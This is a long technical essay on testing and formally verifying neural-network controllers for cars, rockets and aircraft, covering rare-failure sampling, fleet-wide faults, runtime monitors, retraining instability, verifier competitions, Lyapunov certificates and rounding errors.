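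Cheap computing has since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator and the program that judges each run can be trusted. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the judging program overlooks a certain kind of crash, even a billion simulated hours with no reported crashes can't give more than 99 per cent confidence that the car avoids it.

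Littlewood and Strigini also describe a dispute among safety engineers. Some reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, as an invitation to self-delusion. Others argue that since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators are right to certify software by checking that developers followed good practice. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between sets of practices means asking which one leads to fewer accidents, which is a question about probabilities. Their reply is convincing, but answering that question takes data, and they found it discouraging that after 20 years there was still little hard evidence on how well the recommended practices work.

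### Searching for rare failures in simulation

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability p is to simulate random scenes from the operating distribution and count the crashes. With N runs, the typical relative error is about 1/√(pN). If p is one in 100,000, getting the error down to 10 per cent takes 10 million runs.

In importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous scenes more common and corrects for it afterwards. Suppose a controller fails in one in five scenes with ice and a low sun, and that only one scene in 10,000 has both. The failure probability is 0.00002, so 100,000 random runs will contain about two failures. If the tester makes such scenes a thousand times as common, the same number of runs will contain about 2,000 failures. Counting each as a thousandth of a failure gives the same estimate with far less scatter. However, the tester has to know beforehand which scenes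 to favour.

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to find failures. The algorithm controls disturbances, such as sensor errors and the movements of other drivers, and is rewarded for causing a crash in the most probable way it can. This gives engineers a plausible accident to study, but it does not estimate the failure rate.

Splitting breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. For example, a rocket might need to land within 15 metres of a target. Perhaps one landing in ten misses by more than 3 metres, one in ten of those by more than 6, and so on through 9, 12 and 15. Multiplying the five probabilities gives a one in 100,000 chance of missing by more than 15 metres. After each stage, the simulator slightly varies the worst landings so far to produce the runs for the next. In the ideal case, an estimate with a 10 per cent error takes 4,500 runs per stage, or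 22,500 in all, compared with 10 million without splitting.

Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), replace the sharp cut-offs with a gradual weighting. Let f be a measure of how safely a run went, with failure at γ or below. A scene that ends in failure gets the weight 1, and a safer one gets

e^(−β(f − γ))

When β = 0, all scenes count equally. Raising β in stages moves the sample towards failures. The method uses the slope of f to find which changes make a scene more dangerous. At each stage, a neural network reshapes the sample so that successive stages are easier to compare.

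They compared it with random sampling on five simulated systems, giving each method the same number of simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000. The errors in the table are the square roots of their reported mean squared relative errors over ten trials.

| System | Failure probability | Typical error, random sampling | Typical error, neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 31% |
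| Rocket 1 | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 24 in 100,000 | 29% | 9% |
| Racing car, AttentionAgentRacer | About 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 48% |
| Racing car, WorldModelRacer | About 0.95 in 100,000 | 98% | 35% |

The improvement is large for the rockets and modest for the hill-climbing car, whose failures lie in a very irregular region. Splitting did worse than random sampling for the car.

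The two racing controllers had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one failed about two and a half times as often as the other. An average over ordinary runs therefore says little about rare failures. (The failure probabilities of the racers are themselves uncertain, since they come from 2 million random runs and so from roughly 50 and 19 failures.)

The hill-climbing controller came with a formal proof that it succeeds from every starting position in a certain range if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller sometimes failed. The proof was correct, but it did not cover nonzero starting speeds.

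All these methods require a realistic simulator and a known operating distribution. Their estimates are less reliable if the simulator gives different results when the same run is repeated. Sinha and colleagues assume that the distribution is known, and warn that a gap between the modelled and real distributions could lead to overconfidence. The estimate for Rocket 1 applies to the simulated winds, and real gusts may come in combinations that the model produces too rarely.

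### Extrapolating from small tests

When a search is impractical, one can extrapolate from near misses in a small test. Jones and colleagues did something similar for language models in 2025. For each of a limited number of questions, they estimated the probability that the model would respond harmfully. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as they added questions, so they could forecast the highest probability among up to a thousand times as many questions.

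A deterministic controller either fails on an input or doesn't, so engineers have no intermediate probability to extrapolate from. They need a continuous measure, such as the smallest distance to another road user on each trip. If the closest pass is 80 centimetres in 100 trips, 60 in 1,000 and 40 in 10,000, the trend suggests contact at around a million trips.

The forecast is valid only if the crash is a more extreme version of the near misses, so it can't predict a different kind of failure. For example, a car that doesn't recognise wheelchairs will keep normal distances until it encounters one, so the distances recorded before then won't show the problem.

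Butler and Finelli took data on a program from which engineers had removed six bugs and extended the trend to the ultra-reliable range. According to the fitted line, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that range, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli present this as a reason to give up on the method, not as a forecast.

### One fault in every car

In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and the company recalled its software. Cars that run the same program tend to make the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur, whereas if one human driver passes a stopped bus, the driver behind may well stop.

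Crash statistics can miss a fault like this. Suppose each car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and wrongly passes one in 20 of them. The fleet then commits one violation per 200,000 miles. Almost none of these violations will injure anybody, because an injury requires a child to step out at that moment. The injury rate can therefore look excellent even though the failure rate per stopped school bus is 5 per cent, which is unacceptably high.

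Sharing a program also makes it more likely that many cars will fail at once. Suppose 1,000 cars drive in snow for the first time. If each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of crashing, there will be one crash on average, and about 37 per cent of such fleets will have none. If instead there is a one-in-1,000 chance that snow makes the shared program crash every car, there will usually be no crashes but occasionally 1,000, and the average is still one. Because the cars can all fail for the same reason, 1,000 cars getting through one snowfall is weaker evidence of safety than 1,000 successful independent trials.

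One correction also reaches every car, whereas human drivers have to learn separately. But a correction is new software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that another long run without failures seems to be the only way to be confident that a fix hasn't done this.

### Monitors and backups

A monitor is a program that raises an alarm when the controller seems likely to fail. It might check for a small margin, an unfamiliar image or, in a driving model like Alpamayo, an explanation that suddenly changes. The alarm can make the car slow down or hand over control to another system.

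When failures are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a controller fails on one trip in 10,000, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of the failures and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other trips. In a million trips, it catches 90 failures, misses 10 and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. That is acceptable if the car only slows down a little at each alarm, but if it stops in a motorway lane, the false alarms may cause more crashes than the monitor prevents.

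The detection rate is also hard to establish, because a reliable controller produces few failures to detect. If a monitor catches all ten failures in a test, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses at most 26 per cent of failures. They can cause more failures by adding fog or covering the camera, but these may be easier for the monitor to detect than failures in normal use.

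A backup controller raises a similar problem. Two controllers that each fail in one scene in 1,000 would fail together in one scene in a million if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that failures usually aren't independent, even when separate teams wrote the programs, because an input that makes one program fail is probably difficult, and so more likely to make the other fail. For example, suppose 1 per cent of scenes are difficult, and each controller fails independently in a tenth of those and in no others. Each still fails in one scene in 1,000, but they fail together in one scene in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent across all scenes.

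### An estimate belongs to one set of weights

Engineers retrain controllers to fix faults or add new data. The new network may have the same structure and nearly the same average performance, but the miles driven with the old network are evidence about the old weights, not the new ones.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how different two networks can be after almost the same training. They trained a network up to a certain point, copied it and slightly changed the copy. They then trained both in exactly the same way, with the same data in the same order. To compare them, they blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions. If the blends perform much worse than either network, training has led to two separate solutions.

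Early in training, changing just one weight reliably caused this, but the effect faded quickly as training went on. Networks already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable than ones starting from random weights, although more of this earlier training made some language models less stable.

The distance between the two sets of weights grew, but not exponentially, so despite the title it didn't look like chaos in the sense of a positive Lyapunov exponent. The growth was still large enough that engineers who retrain a network from the same seed, on hardware that adds numbers in a varying order, may get a different network because of a rounding error in the first few minutes.

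Ly and Gong (2025) argue in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* that the basins in neural network training are often riddled. A basin is the set of starting weights from which training leads to a particular solution. In a riddled basin, every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different solution. If so, knowing the starting weights more precisely would hardly help predict the result.

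They measured this with the probability f(ε) that a change of size ε in the starting weights leads to a different solution. For small ε,

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

With φ = 1, making the change ten times smaller would make a different outcome ten times less likely. A toy network with four weights had φ = 0.0126, so halving the probability would require a change about 10²⁴ times smaller. For a 12-layer network trained to recognise handwritten digits, half of them deliberately mislabelled, φ was zero to within 0.002. After a flip of only the last bit of one starting weight, 60.7 per cent of the networks reached the same solution as the original and the rest reached different ones. These networks were trained on a processor that repeats its results exactly, which rules out rounding noise as the cause.

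Ly and Gong conclude that riddling limits prediction more radically than chaos does, because no algorithm can determine in general which solution training will reach, even from exactly known weights. This applies to training that goes on forever. Real training stops after a fixed number of steps, so anyone with the same starting weights, data and repeatable hardware can find the result by running it, though Ly and Gong show that there may be no quicker way.

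It is also less clear how much the differences between solutions matter in practice. In the digit experiment, Ly and Gong distinguished solutions by which neurons in the last hidden layer had shut down, so two networks counted as different might give the same answers to nearly every image. They note that performance stays close to the best across runs, and that their theory doesn't predict how much it varies. Neither paper trained a controller for a machine or measured how often the resulting networks fail in rare situations. The two racing controllers show that controllers with similar averages can have different failure rates, but they came from different methods, not from two runs of the same one.

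Until someone shows that evidence from the old weights applies to the new ones, the cautious course is to restart the count of clean miles after each retraining, which limits what those miles can show. The 100 test cars from the table drive about 1.8 million miles a month. If their developer retrains the network every month, the clean miles on any one set of weights can't support a claimed death rate below about 164 per 100 million miles, roughly 150 times the human rate. Developers can replay old recordings through the new network to see whether it makes the same decisions. But once it chooses a different action, the recording no longer shows what the car would have seen next.

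## What can be proved about a controller before it is used

After every retraining, testers have to start counting miles driven without a failure again, but a computer can repeat a proof on the new weights within hours or even seconds. A proof also covers every input in a stated set, not only the inputs that somebody tried.

To verify a network, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a property that the output should have for all of them. A program called a verifier then searches for a proof that the property always holds, or for a counterexample, an input in the set that violates it. It may run out of time without finding either. For the braking controller, the set might be all distances between 9 and 10 metres combined with all closing speeds between 6 and 6.5 metres per second, and the property might be that the car brakes.

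### Interval bounds

One way to prove this is to run the forward pass on ranges instead of single numbers. The first neuron computes 2v − d, which ranges from 2 (at v = 6 and d = 10) to 4 (at v = 6.5 and d = 9), so h1 lies between 2 and 4. The second neuron computes d − 3v, which lies between −10.5 and −8 and is therefore always negative, so h2 is 0. The score, h1 − 0.5·h2 − 1, then lies between 1 and 3, so the car brakes everywhere in the set. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs with about as much work as two forward passes.

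Interval bounds are fast to compute but ignore how quantities depend on each other. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the score equals 2v − d − 1 throughout this set. The score and the expression both lie between 1 and 3, so interval arithmetic can only show that their difference lies between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. A verifier that tracks formulas instead of ranges proves that the difference is 0 immediately, because it represents h1 as exactly 2v − d and h2 as 0 on this set.

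Formulas also become imprecise when a neuron may be on or off. If the speed is between 4.5 and 5.5 at the same distances, z = 2v − d is between −1 and 2. No straight line matches max(0, z) over that range, so the verifier encloses it between two lines, such as 0 below and (2/3)(z + 1) above. At z = 0, the upper line gives 0.67 instead of 0. These errors add up from layer to layer, and in a deep network the final bounds may be too loose to prove anything.

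### Why exact checking is hard

A verifier can remove this error by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases, since the neuron's output is linear in each. But n undecided neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete even for simple properties. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. Logic puzzles belong to the same family, and we can turn them into networks. Let a and b be 1 for true and 0 for false. To check the condition "a or b", we use a neuron that computes max(0, 1 − a − b), which gives 1 if both are false and 0 otherwise. If we add one such neuron for each condition, and extra neurons to rule out inputs such as 0.5, the sum of the condition neurons'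 outputs can reach 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly find the smallest output of any network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. Most current verifiers use branch and bound, which calculates bounds for the whole set first and splits it into cases only if the bounds are too loose. Splitting one neuron often tightens the bounds enough that many others don't need to be split.

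### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu was the first well-known test of this approach on a realistic controller. Its lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was hard to fit on certified avionics hardware, so a prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that took up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network had 300 neurons in six hidden layers. Engineers had checked earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those simulations could not show that the networks never gave a wrong instruction in encounters that had not been tested.

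Earlier verifiers could handle only networks with about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, first ignores the rule that a neuron with input x must output max(0, x), then repairs the neurons that break it. It splits a neuron into two cases, x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds on the other neurons' values were often enough to determine which case applied to each.

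Reluplex proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead, taking about 11 minutes per network. It also proved that 41 networks keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a certain limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. These proofs took an average of 2.7 hours each, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four networks.

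### Recent competitions

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. An annual competition runs them on the same problems, on hardware of equal cost. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

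The table gives the winner's results on some of the sets.

| Network | Adjustable constants | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Controller of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Controller of a taxiing aircraft, with a model of its camera | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Large image classifier, VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
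| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem for the network with 138 million constants but failed to solve 77 of the 200 problems for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Some of the problems for the large network allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few neurons undecided. Transformers also multiply varying quantities together, and the products are harder to enclose between straight lines. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed the transformer problems, had also removed those that a basic method could easily solve.

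Verifiers are programs, and they contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the judges marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and another tool had 955 because of a last-minute error in how it wrote out its counterexamples. ACT, which had ten incorrect answers on other problems, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result is hard to assess because the set contains few if any known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers, although its developers made it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

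### Reachable sets

All of these proofs cover a network's response to one input, but a crash depends on what the machine does over many steps. Verifying many steps involves the reachable set, which contains every state the machine could be in at a given time, starting from any state in a given set. Verifiers usually calculate a larger but simpler set that contains the reachable set. If this larger set never includes a crash, the machine cannot crash from any of those starting states.

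The braking controller runs ten times a second, as before, so each step reduces the distance by 0.1v and braking lowers the speed by 0.5. The table shows interval bounds applied step by step.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 10 | 6 to 6.5 | 1 to 3 | brake |
| 0.1 | 8.35 to 9.4 | 5.5 to 6 | 0.6 to 2.65 | brake |
| 0.2 | 7.75 to 8.85 | 5 to 5.5 | 0.15 to 2.25 | brake |
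| 0.3 | 7.2 to 8.35 | 4.5 to 5 | −0.35 to 1.8 | either |
| 0.4 | 6.7 to 7.9 | 4 to 5 | −0.9 to 2.3 | either |

At 0.3 seconds, the score may be positive or negative, so the analysis has to allow for both actions, and the range of speeds doubles in the next step. From then on, the analysis includes a car that keeps rolling at 5 metres per second, and after 1.8 seconds it can no longer rule out a collision at that speed. No real car would keep rolling like this, because any car travelling at 5 metres per second in these ranges brakes at once, but the intervals do not record which speeds lead to braking. A better verifier would treat the two actions separately. At 0.3 seconds, only cars slower than about 4.7 metres per second can fail to brake, so the speed at 0.4 seconds lies between 4 and 4.7.

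The shape used to enclose the set also matters. Suppose a machine's motion turns a square set by 45 degrees at every step. The true set never grows, but an upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If each step turns the previous box and draws a new upright box around it, the box is 32 times as wide as the original after ten steps. CORA, one of the competing tools, reduces this growth by using shapes with slanted sides that can turn with the motion.

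Chaos like that of the simulated walking robots makes verification even harder, because even a perfectly calculated reachable set spreads out. Under the rule x → 4x(1 − x), the starting values between 0.300 and 0.301 spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 within 12 steps. A better verifier can't reduce this spread, because the states really do spread that far.

### Proofs that hold at every step

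A chaotic system can still have properties that provably hold forever. For example, if x starts between 0 and 1, the rule x → 4x(1 − x) always keeps it there. Proving this for one step is enough, because the result of each step meets the conditions for the next. A set that a system cannot leave once inside it is called forward invariant. Chaos prevents engineers from proving where the state will be, but not necessarily from proving that it will stay within safe limits.

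The same method works for the braking controller, where the step-by-step bounds failed. Let s = 2v − d − 1, so that the car brakes when s is positive. A step without braking raises s by 0.1v, and a step with braking changes it by 0.1v − 1. The speed never exceeds 6.5, so braking always lowers s by at least 0.35. A step without braking starts with s at or below 0, so it ends with s at most 0.65. Since s starts at no more than 3, it falls below 0.65 within seven steps, while the car is still over 4 metres from the obstacle, and never rises above 0.65 again. At the obstacle d is close to 0, so if the car gets there, it is moving at less than 0.9 metres per second.

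The car does sometimes reach the obstacle. At 0.5 metres per second or less, 2v − 1 is not positive, so the controller never brakes. A car that starts at d = 10 and v = 6 slows down in stages and then hits the obstacle at 0.5 metres per second. The earlier assumption that the controller always stops in time at lower speeds was therefore not quite right. Attempting a proof is often useful because it forces the engineer to examine cases that seemed too harmless to test.

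For larger systems, a second network can learn the boundary of the safe set. The verifier then has to prove that every state inside the boundary is safe and leads to another state inside it. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, with two to six state variables. The three best tools proved six and found counterexamples to the other six.

### Lyapunov functions

A forward invariant set shows that the machine stays safe, but engineers may also want to prove that the machine settles at a target. They can do this with a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. A Lyapunov function proves that every trajectory from a stated region approaches the target, whereas a Lyapunov exponent, named after the same mathematician, is only an average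 rate.

Consider a pole that would tip over on its own, with a tilt e that grows by 20 per cent per step. A motor corrects the tilt by e, but by no more than 0.5 degrees at a time:

next e = 1.2e − u

u = max(0, e + 0.5) − max(0, e − 0.5) − 0.5

The second line is a network with two neurons. Let V = e², where e is the tilt in degrees. If the tilt is at most 0.5 degrees, the next tilt is 0.2e, so V falls by 96 per cent. For larger tilts to the right, the next tilt is 1.2e − 0.5, which is smaller than e as long as e is below 2.5, so V falls there too. Tilts to the left work the same way. The controller is therefore certain to bring the pole upright from any tilt of less than 2.5 degrees. From 2.4 degrees, the tilt first falls to 2.38, whereas from 2.6 it rises to 2.62 and the pole eventually falls over. This range of tilts is the region of attraction, the set of states from which the machine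 returns to its target. A motor twice as strong would make it twice as wide.

With several state variables, the state can leave a region even if V decreases everywhere in it. Engineers therefore certify a region of the form V < c that lies entirely within the area where V decreases. The state can't leave this region, because V would have to rise to c. The certified region is often smaller than the true region of attraction, because the level sets of V may not match its shape or the verifier's bounds may be too loose near the edge.

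Recent methods train the controller and the Lyapunov function together. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) describes an exact method for systems with two to four state variables. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) also trained observers, which are networks that estimate the state from incomplete sensor readings. During training they used a search that took little compute to find states that violated the Lyapunov conditions, and they ran a full verifier only at the end. They produced what they describe as the first verified neural controllers and observers of this kind for a pendulum and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi and Li (2024) instead used the verifier's bounds during training and split difficult regions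 into smaller ones. They report larger certified regions and faster verification.

These systems are small because the work can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into 100 parts gives 10,000 boxes for a pendulum with two variables and a trillion for a quadrotor with six. Verifiers reduce this work by splitting boxes only where they need to, and in 2025 a new technique in α,β-CROWN more than halved the running time for one set of Lyapunov problems. But a humanoid robot has dozens of state variables in its joint angles and speeds alone.

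The certificate also applies only to the model of the machine used in the proof. In the quadrotor problems of the 2026 competition, a small network trained to imitate the quadrotor's motion replaces the equations of flight. The 68 proofs therefore apply to an approximation of a simulated quadrotor. To extend them to a real one, engineers would need to bound the difference between the approximation and the real motion, including in gusts or with a worn propeller.

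### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most verifiers assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds. In the earlier example of a car moving slowly towards a wall, the exact score is 0, so one can prove that the car doesn't brake. But if the computer uses the shortened rule, rounding makes the car brake. The proof is correct for exact arithmetic but doesn't apply to the program running in the car.

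Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier itself. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted a verifier's result that a network was robust. They concluded that a verifier has to model rounding either accurately or conservatively, both in its own calculations and in the network.

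Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that a verifier can give wrong guarantees even if it handles its own rounding carefully. Its bounds may be valid for the real-number network, but the deployed network's output can lie outside them because it also depends on the number format and the order of the additions. They proved that this can happen with the standard methods, and every verifier they tested gave wrong guarantees for some deployed networks. They built those networks to cause this failure, so the result doesn't show that guarantees often fail for ordinary networks, but it does matter if a developer gets a network from someone they don't trust.

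For an ordinary network, a proof with a margin can still hold despite rounding errors. In the first example, the score was at least 1 throughout the set. If an engineer can show that rounding changes the score by at most 0.01, the deployed controller also brakes throughout the set. The engineer has to calculate that limit for the actual network, because huge weights that nearly cancel can turn small rounding errors into large ones.

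Fixing the order of the additions makes the limit much easier to calculate. If an onboard computer always adds in the same order, interval arithmetic that uses the same order and number format and rounds its bounds outwards will enclose the deployed result. Szász and colleagues describe deployed networks as inherently stochastic, which is too strong for such a computer. If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for every order that might occur.

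Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a multiple of a fixed step, say 0.001. Adding 0.002, 0.003 and 1 then gives 1.005 in any order, because sums of whole steps need no rounding as long as they stay within range. Only the multiplications round, each by at most half a step. A neuron with 100 inputs is therefore off by at most 0.05, and the verifier can add this to its bounds. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising way to get proofs that hold for the deployed network. However, the developer must choose a step small enough for accuracy and a range large enough for every sum.

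The competition's judges face the same difficulty. Since 2026 they have run each proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it gets its points, but a tool that claimed to have proved the property loses none. This seems to have happened on a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control. The winner reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each found 17 counterexamples. At least one problem must therefore have both a claimed proof and a claimed counterexample, and the judges penalised no tool.

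### The objection from camera images

The most serious objection is that nobody can write down what to prove for a controller with a camera. The input set should contain every image the camera might realistically record, and the property should state the right action for each. Engineers cannot exactly define "an image with a pedestrian in it", and if they could, they would hardly need a network to recognise one.

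Most proofs about image networks start from a particular photograph. They show that no pixel change up to a set size alters the network's answer, which rules out adversarial examples within that limit. They don't cover photographs that nobody checked, and they don't show that the answer is right, since a network that labels every image "road" would also pass.

The changes can also be tiny compared with those on a road. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns an indoor robot whose camera moves. The winner proved 93 of the 100 problems, for movements as small as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, which is much less than a bump in the floor would cause.

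Even with a few well-defined inputs, the right answer can be hard to specify. Katz and colleagues used a verifier to check 36 networks for the property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and 35 violated it. The networks are meant to favour repeating their previous instruction, even when it was a turn, so the violations were acceptable and helped the engineers discover that they had specified the wrong property.

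#### Generated images

One approach, used for the taxiing aircraft in the table, is to replace the camera with a generative model, a network that produces artificial images. The model generates an image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its angle to that line, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The controller then chooses an action from the image. A verifier can treat the two networks as one large network with only four inputs. In 59 of 60 regions, the winning verifier proved that the controller's output stays within a stated margin of a simple linear formula, which engineers could then use to analyse the closed loop.

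The engineer knows where the aircraft is before the generator produces the image, and so can say what the correct output is. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and two numbers cannot represent every combination of puddles, shadows, worn paint and parked vehicles. Testers can measure how often real images resemble generated ones, but the resulting claim about the real aircraft is then partly statistical.

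#### A simple monitor with a fallback

Another approach is to leave the network unverified and prove properties of a simple program that can overrule it. This program checks whether the machine still has room for a safe manoeuvre, whereas a learned failure monitor estimates whether the network is making a mistake.

For the braking car, which needs v²/10 metres to stop, the monitor could brake whenever

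d < v²/10 + 0.1v + 1

The term 0.1v is the distance the car covers in one step, and the 1 is a safety margin in metres. Suppose the network can only brake or let the car roll. If the monitor doesn't intervene at a given step, the car has at least v²/10 + 1 metres left after that step, which is enough to stop with a metre to spare if the monitor brakes then. At 20 metres per second, the monitor brakes at any distance below 43 metres, so it prevents the crash that the network causes by waiting until 39 metres to brake. It also prevents the bump at 0.5 metres per second. The proof holds for any network, even one with random weights.

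The proof depends on how well the brakes and sensors work. On a wet road where the car slows by only 3 metres per second per second, it needs 67 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the monitor starts braking at 43 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If it gets the distance from the same vision network, it is subject to that network's mistakes, and if it uses a separate radar, it may brake for a drinks can. Developers do face pressure to weaken such a monitor, as Uber did when it delayed its test car's emergency braking for a second to avoid violent reactions to false alarms.

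A monitor is most useful when the machine has a simple safe manoeuvre. A slow delivery robot can usually just stop, but a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall over. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must be a second controller that can fly it, and someone has to verify that controller too.

#### Restricted conditions

Developers can also limit where the controller operates until the remaining situations are simple enough to describe. Verifying a shuttle that follows a fenced track at 15 kilometres per hour requires fewer assumptions than verifying a taxi in city traffic. Developers may also be able to replace the camera with a few sensors whose errors have known limits, which would make the controller more like ACAS Xu, where verification works well.

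Limiting the conditions in which the machine may operate makes proofs more practical but the product less useful, and something still has to detect when the machine leaves those conditions. Speed limits and map boundaries are easy to check, but fog is harder because a program that detects it from camera images would need the same kind of proof as the controller. A dedicated visibility sensor avoids this problem, provided the developers know how thick the fog can be before the controller's assumptions fail.
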